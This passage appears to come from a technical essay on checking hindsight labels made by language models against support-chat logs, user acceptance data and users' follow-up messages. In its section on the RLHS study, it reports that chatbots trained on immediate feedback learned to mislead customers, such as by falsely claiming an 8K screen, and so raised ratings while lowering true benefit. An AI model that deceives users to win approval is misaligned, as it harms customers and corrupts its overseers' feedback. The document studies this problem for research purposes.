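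The test needs a baseline, because a model sometimes changes its answer even when the input stays the same. Suppose a developer tests 200 turns, and 30 labels change when the ending changes. When the developer asks again with the original ending, 6 labels change. The ending then accounts for roughly 24 of the 200 labels, or 12%. The direction of the changes also matters, because a model that copies from the ending should answer "ready" more often when the chat ends in a refund.

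Swapping endings between existing chats would take less work than writing new ones, but the customer's name and order would change halfway through, and a capable model would probably detect the swap. It's better to rewrite the real ending and keep those details consistent. Ding and colleagues report no test of this kind.

Asking the labeller to explain its label is a poor way to find out whether it relied on later turns. *The Silent Judge* (2025) tested cues about who had written an answer and when. Both judge models chose answers marked "New" more often, and favoured answers attributed to an expert over those attributed to an unnamed human, a language model or an unknown source. Their written reasons often didn't mention the cue. A labeller could likewise copy its label from turn 12 and still give a plausible explanation based on turn 9.

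### Judging a decision by its result

Developers may also want to know whether the agent was right to issue the refund. Knowing the ending can then cause a different error, *outcome bias*, which means judging a decision by how it turned out. *Teaching common cognitive biases and associated errors in veterinary neurologic diagnosis* distinguishes it from hindsight bias, which concerns how foreseeable the result seems. Outcome bias can make an unnecessary treatment look like a good decision because the animal recovered, even if it would have recovered anyway.

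In the shop, an agent might refund the boots without validating the purchase. This breaks the rules, and the agent is lucky that the customer happens to be honest. But a labeller that has read the customer's friendly goodbye may approve of the refund.

LLM judges can make a similar mistake with reasoning. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among their known biases, meaning that a judge may overlook faulty steps when the final result is correct. Its example is an argument that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because 3.8 has fewer digits. The conclusion is true, but by the same rule 3.1 would be greater than 3.85.

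Comparing labels with outcomes won't reveal this bias. A labeller that has it rates decisions by how they turned out, so its labels agree closely with the outcomes. A better test would include cases in which the agent followed the rules but the result was bad, or broke them and the result was good.

### Labels that no live agent could match

Even if the labeller judges well and doesn't copy, hindsight can make a label unfair to the agent that learns from it. Suppose the customer gives an order number at turn 4 and corrects a typing error in it at turn 10. A careful labeller with hindsight correctly marks the refund as not ready until turn 10. But nobody could have known at turn 4 that the number was wrong, so a live agent that proposed the refund then would be penalised for a sensible decision.

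This puts a ceiling on the score that any live agent can reach. Imagine many chats with the same first five turns, 60% of which end in a refund and 40% in an exchange. The hindsight labeller has read the endings and marks the right action every time. The best a live agent can do is always to propose the refund, which matches 60% of the labels. If each turn has one correct action $a$, and $h_t$ is the conversation up to turn $t$, the ceiling is

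$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a P(a \mid h_t)\right],$$

the probability of the likeliest action, averaged over all turns. An agent that scores 55% on these chats looks mediocre against a maximum of 100%, but it has nearly reached the real limit.

The effect on training is milder. An agent trained on thousands of such chats can learn that refunds follow in about 60% of them, which is a useful forecast. Learn-to-Ask, a training method that takes its labels from the later turns, depends on the same averaging over many chats. The danger is that the agent will treat the forecast as permission to act. Looking up an account unnecessarily does little harm, but a refund to someone who wanted an exchange has to be undone. Ding and colleagues evaluate proposals rather than actions the agent carries out itself, and recommend that a person be able to stop any of them, which limits the damage.

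A developer could find the unfair labels by comparing the hindsight and causal labels for each turn. Where they differ, someone who has read only the earlier turns could decide whether the hindsight label could have been known at that point. Ding and colleagues have produced both sets of labels for all 10,042 chats, but their published comparison contains only totals.

### When the label is about the consequences

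The labelling model needs to see the outcome when the label depends on it. For example, whether a shop assistant's advice was good depends on whether the customer ended up with a product that met their needs. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method based on this idea.

Developers commonly tune chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which evaluators compare responses and training favours the ones they prefer. Evaluators usually give feedback right after the conversation, so it reflects what they expect to happen, which the chatbot can influence. Suppose a chatbot falsely claims that a television has an 8K screen, and the customer is 90% sure of this. If the purchase is worth 1 with such a screen and −1 without it, the customer expects a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 but gets −1.

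Liang and colleagues express the difference through two expectations, simplified here:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b^H}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}[U(s)].$$

$U(s)$ is the benefit to the user if the world is in state $s$. The foresight value uses $b^H$, the evaluator's belief after the conversation. The hindsight value uses $P^W$, the probabilities given by a *world model*, a language model that simulates what happens next. The developer can leave the conversation out of the world model's prompt so that the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes.

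In the simulated shop, the customer chose among three products whose features only the chatbot could see. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the result of the purchase and gave the feedback. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons. When the customer gave feedback immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the true benefit fell below zero. When the feedback came after the simulated result, both rose.

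Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the help of chatbots trained in these two ways:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated results |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the product fitted | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

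True utility is −1 for a product that doesn't meet the customer's requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. The immediate ratings are almost the same, so nobody could have told from them that one chatbot was misleading its customers. The chatbots were small models from 2024, and larger ones may behave differently, but the gap in true utility is large.

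The evaluator in this method is meant to see the outcome, so this isn't a leak. It would become one if a developer compared its ratings with the same purchase results and reported the agreement as evidence that the evaluator judges advice well.

Outcome bias is a smaller problem in this shop than elsewhere, because a product either meets the requirement or doesn't, and good advice rarely ends badly. Where luck matters more, the labelling model could rate a sound recommendation too low because of a single bad result. A recorded chat has only one outcome, but a simulator can reduce this risk by running the same decision many times and averaging the results.

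## What does a label with no matching event show?

In the shop chats, the agents took 28,292 of the hindsight labeller's proposed actions at some point and never took the other 25,274 (47%). Ding and colleagues call these unmatched labels "pure noise in training data".

The paper treats the 47% of labels with no matching event as noise, but it also acknowledges that more actions were suitable than occurred. These claims conflict. If some suitable actions never happened, even a perfect labeller would produce unmatched labels, so 47% can't be the share of noise. And if every unmatched label were noise, the agents would have taken every suitable action the model found, so a proactive assistant using these labels could only have made them faster.

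The chat about the boots shows how a correct label can go unmatched. At turn 9 the agent could offer either a refund or an exchange, and a good labeller marks both. The customer takes only one, so at most one of the two labels can match. The customer might also decline an offer, the agent might overlook it, or the model may be wrong. All of these cases look the same in the log because none of them produces a click.

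### Outcomes that nobody could record

Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, describe the general difficulty using bail decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. Nobody learns what the detained defendants would have done, and the released ones aren't a random sample. (The "labels" in the name are observed outcomes, not a model's judgements.)

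Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can go wrong when only selected patients receive the definitive examination. Counting every action that nobody took as unsuitable is much the same mistake as counting every unexamined patient as healthy.

The problem is worse when the new system is supposed to behave differently from the people in the data. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the evaluation data come from the decision process that developers want to improve. If an assistant proposes a refund that the agents tend to overlook, the proposal will count as an error when compared with a log of what those agents did.

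### How many unmatched labels could be right?

*Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) formally treats data in which a mark means "yes" and a missing mark means "unknown". Elkan and Noto took 2,453 records from a specialised protein database and drew 4,906 others at random from a general one. The specialised database lacked all 4,906, but a manual search found that 348 of them, or 7%, belonged in it.

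To apply their method to the chats, let $x$ be a model label together with its conversation. Let $y = 1$ if the label is valid, and $s = 1$ if the agent took the action. Elkan and Noto make two assumptions, which here mean that

- every matched label is valid, and
- agents act on each valid opportunity with the same probability $c$, whatever the conversation looks like.

It follows that

$$p(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{p(s=1 \mid x)}{c}.$$

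Averaged over all labels, the share of valid labels is the share of matched labels divided by $c$. In the shop chats about 53 of every 100 labels match. If agents act on 80% of valid opportunities, then 53 / 0.8, or about 66, of the labels were valid. If they act on 60%, about 88 were. With $m$ as the share that match, the chance that an unmatched label is valid is

$$p(y=1 \mid s=0) = \frac{1-c}{c} \cdot \frac{m}{1-m}.$$

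| Valid opportunities acted on | Valid labels out of 100 | Valid but unmatched | Chance that an unmatched label is valid |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 53 | 0 | 0% |
| 80% | 66 | 13 | 28% |
| 60% | 88 | 35 | 75% |
| 53% | 100 | 47 | 100% |

The phrase "pure noise" fits only the top row. Below 53% the assumptions break down, because there would be more valid labels than labels.

Which row is closest to the truth depends partly on what "valid" means. If an action is valid when the shop's guidelines call for it, the agents probably took most of the valid actions, and many of the unmatched labels are wrong. If an action is valid whenever the agent had the details to carry it out, the agents had far more valid actions than they needed and may have taken only a small share of them. Ding and colleagues' labelling form is closer to the second meaning, because it mostly tracks whether the details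 are present.

Elkan and Noto also propose estimating $c$ by training a classifier to predict which examples have a mark, then averaging its output over examples known to be positive. In a synthetic test where 20% of the positives had marks, this gave 0.193. But the estimate is accurate only if the features leave little doubt about which examples are positive. If the true rate is 80%, but the chats in which agents issued refunds are, judging by their features, only 70% likely on average to justify one, the estimate would be 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A developer would then conclude that 95 of the 100 labels were valid instead of 66.

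A developer who only wants to discard the least plausible labels doesn't need $c$. They can rank the labels by how likely the agent was to act, because dividing every probability by the same number doesn't change their order, as *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) notes.

### When agents don't act at random

The constant-rate assumption is the weaker of the two. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, observe that recorded positives are often those that were easier to obtain or more obvious. Similarly, a support agent is more likely to take an obvious step than a subtle one.

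In an invented example, the proposed action is an account look-up in 60 of 100 labels and a discount in the other 40. Agents make 90% of the valid look-ups but offer only 25% of the valid discounts.

| | Labels | Matched | Valid | Chance that an unmatched label is valid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Account look-up | 60 | 45 | 50 | 33% |
| Discount | 40 | 8 | 32 | 75% |
| Total | 100 | 53 | 82 | 62% |

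A developer who measured the match rate on look-ups and applied it to all the labels would divide the 53 matched labels by 0.9 and estimate about 59 valid labels, when there were 82. Worse, deleting the unmatched labels would remove 24 of the 32 valid discounts but only 5 of the 50 valid look-ups. An assistant trained on the remaining labels would learn to propose what agents already do.

Estimating a separate rate for each kind of action helps if the developer can measure it. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* notes that methods usually either estimate each example's chance of being recorded or make overly restrictive assumptions. No estimate helps if the rate is zero. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that standard corrections need every case to have some chance of entering the data, which is rarely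 realistic when experts all decide the same way. If no agent ever offers a discount to a customer who has already had a refund, the log contains no evidence for judging labels in those cases.

Agents may also act on information that isn't in the transcript, such as a fraud warning on their screen. When decision-makers have information that isn't in the data, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reports a range of possible values and gives a single value only under further assumptions. If every match is valid but the rate is unknown, a similar range for the shop chats would be wide, from 53 to 100 valid labels in every 100.

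### A match can mislead too

Agents can take an action for reasons unrelated to whether it was right, so a matched label can still be wrong. If agents acted on 80% of valid opportunities, 5 wrong labels among the 53 matched ones would lower the estimate of valid labels from 66 to 60.

A label that begins too late can still pass the early-ready check if the agent also acted late. If the agent could have issued the refund at turn 6 but issued it at turn 12, a label that begins at turn 12 passes with a margin of 0. Similarly, if the agent issues a refund by mistake, a label that makes the same mistake looks correct.

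Habit is harder to detect, because it affects many chats in the same direction. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) studied support operators working with an AI copilot, which proposes the next step for a person to accept or correct. The operators sometimes opened an extra tab or panel for an optional check. A labeller that learned to expect this check would match the log without having found anything the customer needed.

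### What people do when they get a suggestion

When outcomes are missing, researchers can show people the proposed action and record whether they accept it. Borovkov and colleagues' copilot does this for critical steps, such as sending a message or closing a chat. Researchers have also often tested assistants with programmers. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day field study in which an assistant made 229 unrequested offers to improve the code of 15 professional developers. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) varied how long an assistant waited before suggesting code.

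*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) classifies users' replies to 395 proposals about how to proceed, which assistants made in ordinary chatbot conversations. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) tests assistants on users simulated by GPT-5-mini.

| Study | Suggestion | Positive response | What counts as positive |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Borovkov and colleagues | Click, close or transfer | 85–92% | Operator accepts |
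| Borovkov and colleagues | Message to the customer | 51% | Operator accepts |
| Kuo and colleagues | Review after saving finished changes | 52% | Developer opens the suggestion |
| Kuo and colleagues | Help after an unclear request | 46% | Developer opens the suggestion |
| Kuo and colleagues | Help after declining an AI edit | 31% | Developer opens the suggestion |
| Al Awad and colleagues | Code, shown without delay | 4.9% | Developer accepts the code |
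| Al Awad and colleagues | Code, after an adaptive delay | 18.6% | Developer accepts the code |
| *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* | Proposal in a chat | 51% | User agrees, fully or partly, or just carries on with it |
| *Proactive Agent Research Environment* | Proposal by the best model | 72% | Simulated user accepts |

The rates range from 5% to 92%, so there is no general figure for how often proactive suggestions are right. They vary partly because the studies count different things as a yes. In the study by Kuo and colleagues, developers decided whether to open a suggestion before they had read it, so a dismissal can't have been a judgement on the proposed code.

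Even when people have read the suggestion, a rejection is weak evidence of an error. Borovkov and colleagues analysed 9,370 rejections from four days of use. They had annotators review 100 examples from each of seven groups, then scaled up the results. They estimate that the model was wrong in 43.2% of rejections and that its suggestion was acceptable in 37.2%, where operators had, for instance, softened the wording or followed a different permitted procedure. In another 6.9%, the copilot lacked something it needed, such as an image the customer had sent. Operators accepted 51% of the proposed messages. If 37.2% of the rejected messages were also acceptable, the total would be about 69%, though this is a rough guess because the mix of reasons probably differs for messages.

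Timing also affects whether developers accept a suggestion. Al Awad and colleagues raised acceptance from 4.9% to 15.4% with a fixed delay, and to 18.6% with a delay that adapted to the developer's recent responses. The share of suggestions that developers rejected without reading fell from 8.3% to 0.36%. Only nine developers used the tool enough to count, and the conditions ran one after another, so some of the gain may come from developers getting used to the tool. Even so, developers can evidently reject a correct suggestion because it arrives a second too early. Acceptance is only a partly fair test of a label that claims an action is ready *now*, because it also depends on when the interface displays the suggestion.

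Besides accepting or rejecting a proposal, the simulated users could ignore it and look for more information first. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* treats this as a sign that the proposal came too soon. For the best model, 7.8% of responses were rejections, which leaves about 20% in which the user ignored the proposal. A log with only "accepted" and "not accepted" would combine rejected and ignored proposals, although a rejection suggests that the action is wrong and ignoring the proposal suggests that its timing is.

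A user's silence also belongs in its own category. In the chatbot conversations, users explicitly agreed to only 7% of proposals and neither acknowledged nor built on 24%. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), which covers 1,100 unrequested suggestions, writers ignored suggestions when they already knew what to write next, so an ignored suggestion may have been correct but unnecessary. Developers likewise told Kuo and colleagues that rejections often came from switching tasks rather than disapproval.

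Borovkov and colleagues suggest making the signal more useful by replacing accept and reject with graded answers, such as "acceptable with minor edits", "missing verification" and "wrong workflow route". Grading takes the operator a few seconds per suggestion. An acceptance still doesn't prove that the suggestion was right, since a busy operator may accept whatever the copilot proposes.

### Rereading the chats

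Showing suggestions requires a live system. For chats that are already over, the closest substitute is to ask people which actions were possible at each turn, and existing work suggests that they would find many good labels among the unmatched ones. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), models marked passages in texts, for example to flag propaganda techniques, and the researchers then judged the marks without knowing who had made them. They considered about half of the models' marks correct, yet these correct marks shared only 24% of their characters with human annotations of the same texts. In a smaller sample, they considered only 45% of the human annotations correct. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) also reports that models flagged many real inconsistencies that were missing from the human-made dataset. Both papers compared models' labels with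 human annotations instead of later events, but in either comparison, a label without a match isn't necessarily wrong.

The annotation protocol that Ding and colleagues describe would fill this gap for the chats if annotators recorded the whole window of suitable turns. If the window ran from turn 9 to turn 14, an unmatched refund label at turn 10 would be correct and one at turn 16 would be wrong. For actions that never became ready or stopped being relevant, annotators write a short reason, such as "user declined". They can also add actions that both the model and the agent missed, which comparing labels with clicks cannot reveal.

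Rereading is slow but feasible for a sample. At ten minutes per chat (a guess), checking 300 unmatched labels from different chats would take 50 hours and give the share of valid ones to within about six percentage points. Mixing in some matched labels, without telling annotators which are which, would test the assumption that every match is valid. It would also keep annotators from marking a label down because they know it had no match.

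Annotators should be asked about the action and its timing, because if they judge finished help, they will also judge how well the assistant carried it out. In *HALO* (2026), people found 59.0% of proactive responses acceptable when the assistant had read relevant files or records, and 40.8% when it hadn't. The gap fell to about 9 points when the analysis compared responses at the same moment and adjusted for differences between models. Annotators have only the transcript, so they can establish that a refund was possible at turn 9, but not that it would have left the customer better off.

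### Comparing agents and randomising

Existing logs can provide some evidence on this last point, because agents differ. Lakkaraju and colleagues use such differences in a method they call contraction. A lenient judge releases many defendants whom a strict judge would detain, so those defendants' outcomes are on record. The method takes the lenient judge's releases and removes the defendants with the highest predicted risk until the release rate equals a stricter judge's. It then compares how many of the remaining defendants fail to appear with how many of the stricter judge's releases do.

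The same idea works in the shop if chats reach agents more or less at random. Some agents offer refunds more readily than others, and their chats show what followed when an agent took an opportunity that most colleagues would not have taken. This costs the shop almost nothing, but it covers only actions that some agents take.

A randomised experiment can measure the effect of showing the agent a suggestion. Whenever the model marks an action as ready, the system decides at random whether the agent sees the suggestion. The two groups of cases then differ only by chance and by the suggestion, so a difference in later complaints or repeat contacts that is larger than chance would explain is an effect of showing it. For a harmless action such as an account look-up, the system could randomise the action itself. For refunds, it is safer to randomise only the suggestion and let the agent decide.

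This kind of test needs many cases. If suggestions reduced repeat contacts from 20% to 17%, a developer would need about 2,600 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Rare actions may never reach that number, and testing each kind of action separately multiplies the total needed.

Borovkov and colleagues had enough traffic to randomise by customer, with about 15,500 in each group. Their system cut operators' active time per customer from 227 to 139 seconds, and blind reviewers found no statistically significant difference in how correctly cases were resolved. The experiment tested the whole system, so it doesn't show which suggestions saved the time. To learn whether unmatched labels are worth acting on, a developer would have to randomise those suggestions specifically, such as discounts that agents seldom offer on their own.

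## What do users' later messages and behaviour reveal?

After reading a chatbot's answer, the user either writes again or leaves. Most conversations produce no log of clicks, so the user's next message is often the only evidence of the outcome. Someone has to interpret that message before a developer can compare it with a label.

Suppose the shop now has a chatbot, and the customer with the wrong-sized boots asks how to return them. The oracle model labels the chatbot's answer as helpful. The customer then writes, "no, I bought them in your store, not online". This reply is evidence against the label, and the customer gave it without anyone asking for a rating.

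### From a reply to a category

Researchers collect such evidence from thousands of conversations by having a language model sort the replies. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) uses five categories, four of them negative. The examples here come from the invented chat.

| Category | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Asks again because the answer missed the request | "I meant, how do I send them back?" |
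| Correction | Points out an error and gives the right information | "No, I bought them in your store" |
| Complaint | Objects without giving the right information | "That's wrong" |
| Request for clarification | Doubts the answer or asks the chatbot to check it | "Are you sure it's free?" |
| Praise | Confirms that the answer helped, or gives thanks | "Great, that worked" |

Their prompt contains the whole conversation and a definition of each category. It tells the model to check every user message, skip ordinary ones such as a new question, and quote the rest exactly, giving the category of each. If there is no feedback, the model returns an empty list.

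The developer then has to link each piece of feedback to the answer it is about. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, write a conversation as $u_1, m_1, \dots, u_n, m_n$, where $u_i$ is a user message and $m_i$ is the model's answer to it. They treat a label on $u_i$ as a judgment of $m_{i-1}$, the answer just before it. They acknowledge that this is sometimes wrong, because users may return to an older answer. If the chatbot gives a wrong address early on and the customer notices three answers later, the complaint counts against the most recent answer.

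Feedback can also be about the user's own wishes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. The original recipe may have been good. To remove such cases, they used Gemini 3 Flash to classify whether each piece of feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question, which left 47.9% of the feedback. A human annotator checked 165 of these classifications and found 86.1% correct. So roughly half of what looks like criticism is probably weak evidence about whether the answer was good for people in general.

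When a model sorts customers' replies into categories, the replies are observed outcomes, but the categories are more model labels. If the oracle model both rates the answers and sorts the replies, it may misread the same sentence in the same way both times, and the two labels will agree. It's safer to have a different model sort the replies and have people check a sample.

### How much feedback is there?

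Liu and colleagues annotated every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections, LMSYS-chat-1M and WildChat. People in LMSYS-chat-1M were mostly trying out and comparing chatbots, while WildChat records everyday use of OpenAI's models by people who got free access in exchange for their logs. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.70 on whether a message was feedback and 0.60 on its exact category.

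GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did much worse. It found 35.9% of the feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged were feedback. An older prompt without examples found even less (27.0%), though it made fewer false alarms. Current models would very likely do better, but people's disagreement about the categories limits how much better they could score.

The definition of feedback seems to matter even more than the model. Liu and colleagues counted 30 of the 34 second messages in their WildChat conversations as feedback, and 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onward. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to search all 148,715 WildChat conversations with more than one turn, and found feedback in about 12.8% of them. If the 34 conversations are typical, a detector that missed two thirds of the feedback would still flag more than a quarter of conversations from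 the second message alone, so the two papers must use different definitions of feedback.

Liu and colleagues treat a request like "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as implicit feedback, because it implies that the first plot fell short. *WildFeedback* uses a list of nine signs of satisfaction, including thanks and following the model's advice, and nine signs of dissatisfaction, including pointing out a factual error and asking for a revision. GPT-4o's labels agreed with human experts' labels at a kappa of 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, about as well as the experts agreed with each other. One sign of dissatisfaction is an unrealistic expectation of what the model can do, so even a correctly labelled complaint doesn't always mean the answer was bad.

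### What the next message adds

An older chatbot experiment shows how informative a user's next message can be, and how easily researchers can overestimate its value. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (Shi, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes JUICER, a system for improving chatbots after release. It included a small classifier that judged whether a user was satisfied with a reply. The researchers trained one version on the conversation up to that reply, and another that also read the user's next message.

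The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on good replies and accuracy on bad ones, so guessing scores 50%.

| Data | Without the next message | With the next message |
|---|---:|---:|
| Crowd workers' conversations | 74.5% | 95.8% |
| Conversations with a released chatbot | 56.6% | 59.7% |

Much of the rise from about 75% to 95% is due to how the data was collected. The crowd workers had to explain what was wrong whenever they marked a reply as bad, so a classifier that only recognised explanations of mistakes would do very well. Users of BlenderBot 3, the released chatbot, didn't have to explain anything, and their next message added only 3 points, compared with 21 for the crowd workers. The classifier had not trained on BlenderBot 3 conversations, which probably explains why it scored lower both with and without the next message, but doesn't easily explain why the next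 message helped so much less. Language models have improved a lot since 2022, and a current one would get more out of the same messages, but it still couldn't detect complaints that users never wrote.

The version that reads the next message can help a developer interpret users' replies, but checking its labels against those same replies would be circular.

### Is the feedback too noisy to learn from?

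Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint helps a model improve. They took requests whose answers had drawn negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini answer them again, once given only the original request and once also given the old answer and the user's complaint. They trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations of each kind.

GPT-4 scored the trained models on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 short questions with one follow-up each, and WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users. The results for training data from WildChat were:

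| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No further training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Old answers, sorted by praise and complaint | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Random requests, new answers | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints, new answers | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Requests that drew complaints, new answers using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

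Using the complaint gave the best scores on MT-Bench, but it did clearly worse on WildBench than giving new answers to random requests. With LMSYS data, it again did worse on WildBench, and only Vicuna improved on MT-Bench.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already specific, and that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes instead of following instructions. This seems plausible because the model learns to produce the improved answer from the first request alone, even though the improvement depends on something the user wrote later. After enough examples like the pasta recipe, it may start leaving out the cheese for people who never mentioned being vegan. Hindsight labels can cause the same problem.

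Another test compared the new answers directly, using a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers by how much people would like them. Given only the original request, the reward model scored the answer that used the complaint higher in 19% of LMSYS comparisons and 9% of WildChat comparisons. When it was also given the complaint, the figures rose sharply, to 48% and 44%, but the answers written to address the complaint still won less than half of the comparisons.

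### Judges that miss the correction

Don-Yehiya and colleagues think that evaluators are the main problem. To show this, they needed errors whose correction they could verify. They started with 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Gemini 3 Flash damaged each answer in four ways: it swapped cause and effect, deleted a crucial detail, replaced a name or number, or reversed a logical condition. It also wrote short, casual feedback like a user's, such as "You forgot to import json."

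Two models tried to improve each damaged answer, with and without the feedback. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,000 pieces of real feedback from public conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro decided whether each new answer had resolved the issue. In a separate test, it compared the two new answers without seeing the feedback and chose the better one.

The most informative comparisons are the decisive cases, in which the answer written with feedback resolved the issue and the other one didn't.

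| | Gemini 3 Flash, synthetic | Qwen3-8B, synthetic | Gemini 3 Flash, real | Qwen3-8B, real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Issue resolved without feedback | 86.3% | 42.7% | 70% | 26% |
| Issue resolved with feedback | 95.6% | 77.9% | 89% | 53% |
| Number of decisive cases | 205 | 574 | 215 | 274 |
| Judge preferred the answer that resolved the issue | 54.6% | 80.9% | 34% | 54% |

(A table in the paper gives 49.2% and 80.8% for Qwen's synthetic results. The gain is above 30 points either way.)

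Vaguer feedback also helped, but less. Naming the problem without giving the solution raised the resolution rate by about 6 to 17 points, and telling the model only that it was wrong raised it by about 3 to 10 points.

The synthetic results are fairly strong evidence against the judge. The researchers had introduced the error themselves, and when people checked 64 of the damaged answers to these requests, 92.2% were wrong. Yet in 39% of Gemini 3 Flash's decisive cases, the judge preferred the answer that still contained the error. The judge could recognise these errors when it compared an original answer with its damaged copy, choosing the original at least 96% of the time. It has more difficulty when two answers differ in many ways at once, and the one without feedback often has better wording or formatting. The judge may also miss the same errors as the model that failed to find this one.

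The results on real conversations are much less certain. For these conversations, the resolution measure records only whether the new answer addressed the user's feedback, and the feedback may be wrong. The measure agreed with human annotators at a kappa of 0.81 on synthetic data but only 0.24 on 63 real examples, which is little better than chance.

This makes the 34% hard to interpret, because the same measure selects the decisive cases. Suppose the judge recognises real corrections 54.6% of the time, as it did synthetic ones. The observed 34% would then mean that at least 38% of the supposedly decisive cases weren't decisive (1 − 34/54.6), and more if the judge didn't prefer the other answer in all of those. With a measure this unreliable, that is quite possible. Selecting cases where two verdicts differ also tends to pick out the measure's mistakes, because one wrong verdict is enough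 to create a difference.

Another possible explanation, more favourable to the judge, is that some feedback adds a wish that wasn't in the request. A judge that sees only the request has no basis for preferring the answer that grants that wish. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried to filter out such wishes, but some will have remained.

*WildFeedback* similarly found that GPT-4o didn't reliably prefer answers written to satisfy a user's stated preferences until the researchers gave it those preferences as a checklist. The paper also reports that training on its data worked better than training on UltraFeedback, a popular dataset with ratings from GPT-4. One of its models, based on Llama 3, won 45.5% of its comparisons with a model trained on UltraFeedback and lost 38.8%. However, the two datasets contain different requests, so the advantage may come from real users' requests and not from their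 feedback. Liu and colleagues controlled for this by answering the same requests with and without the complaint.

Both sides may therefore be partly right. A user's correction often contains information that the model lacks, which helps the model revise that particular answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training, but they did no training to test this. When labels are being checked and the oracle model prefers an answer that a user has specifically corrected, a person should review the case before anyone counts the correction as noise.

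### Inferring satisfaction across ChatGPT

OpenAI has applied the same idea to ChatGPT. For a study of how people use it, published in September 2025, Chatterji and colleagues had a model infer whether users were happy with an answer. According to Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*, the model labelled each interaction as good, bad or unknown based on the user's follow-up message. The "unknown" label is useful because without it the model would have to label an interaction good or bad even when the user only replied "ok, next question".

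The study also compared the inferred labels with ratings that users gave directly. It separated messages that ask for information or advice ("Asking") from messages that ask ChatGPT to produce something, such as a draft or code. A passage reproduced in *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?* reports that the "Asking" messages had higher quality by both measures.

This agreement supports broad comparisons, but it doesn't show that the classifier is right about individual messages. Suppose users are satisfied with 80% of answers to questions and 60% of drafts, and the classifier labels half of the messages by coin flip and the rest correctly. It would report 65% and 55%, which is the right order, even though a quarter of its labels would be wrong. A developer could use this classifier to find out which kinds of request go badly, but to select individual answers for training, they would need to know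 how often it agrees with the user on the same message.

### People who say nothing

All of these methods depend on users responding, but most users don't. The JUICER paper notes that BlenderBot 3 users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 5 to 6% of messages. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1 to 3% of chatbot users give such ratings.

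Those who do respond aren't typical. *WildFeedback* found signs of dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and signs of satisfaction in 5,447, and its authors warn that dissatisfied users are more likely to give feedback. A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let $s$ be the true share of satisfied conversations, and suppose that dissatisfied users are $k$ times as likely to show their feelings. If the detector finds both kinds equally well, then

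$$\frac{s}{1-s} = k \cdot \frac{5447}{13582} \approx 0.40\,k.$$

If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally vocal, 29% of conversations were satisfactory. If dissatisfied users are five times as vocal, the share is 67%, and at ten times it is 80%. This ratio, $k$, can't be estimated from the messages alone, so the same data are consistent with a chatbot that mostly fails and one that mostly succeeds. Statistical corrections need some outside information about who responds.

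Some users who stop writing have what they wanted. Others have given up or unknowingly accepted a wrong answer. If a chatbot tells a customer that returns are free and the customer closes the window, the record looks the same whether the answer was right or the customer discovers a week later that there is a fee.

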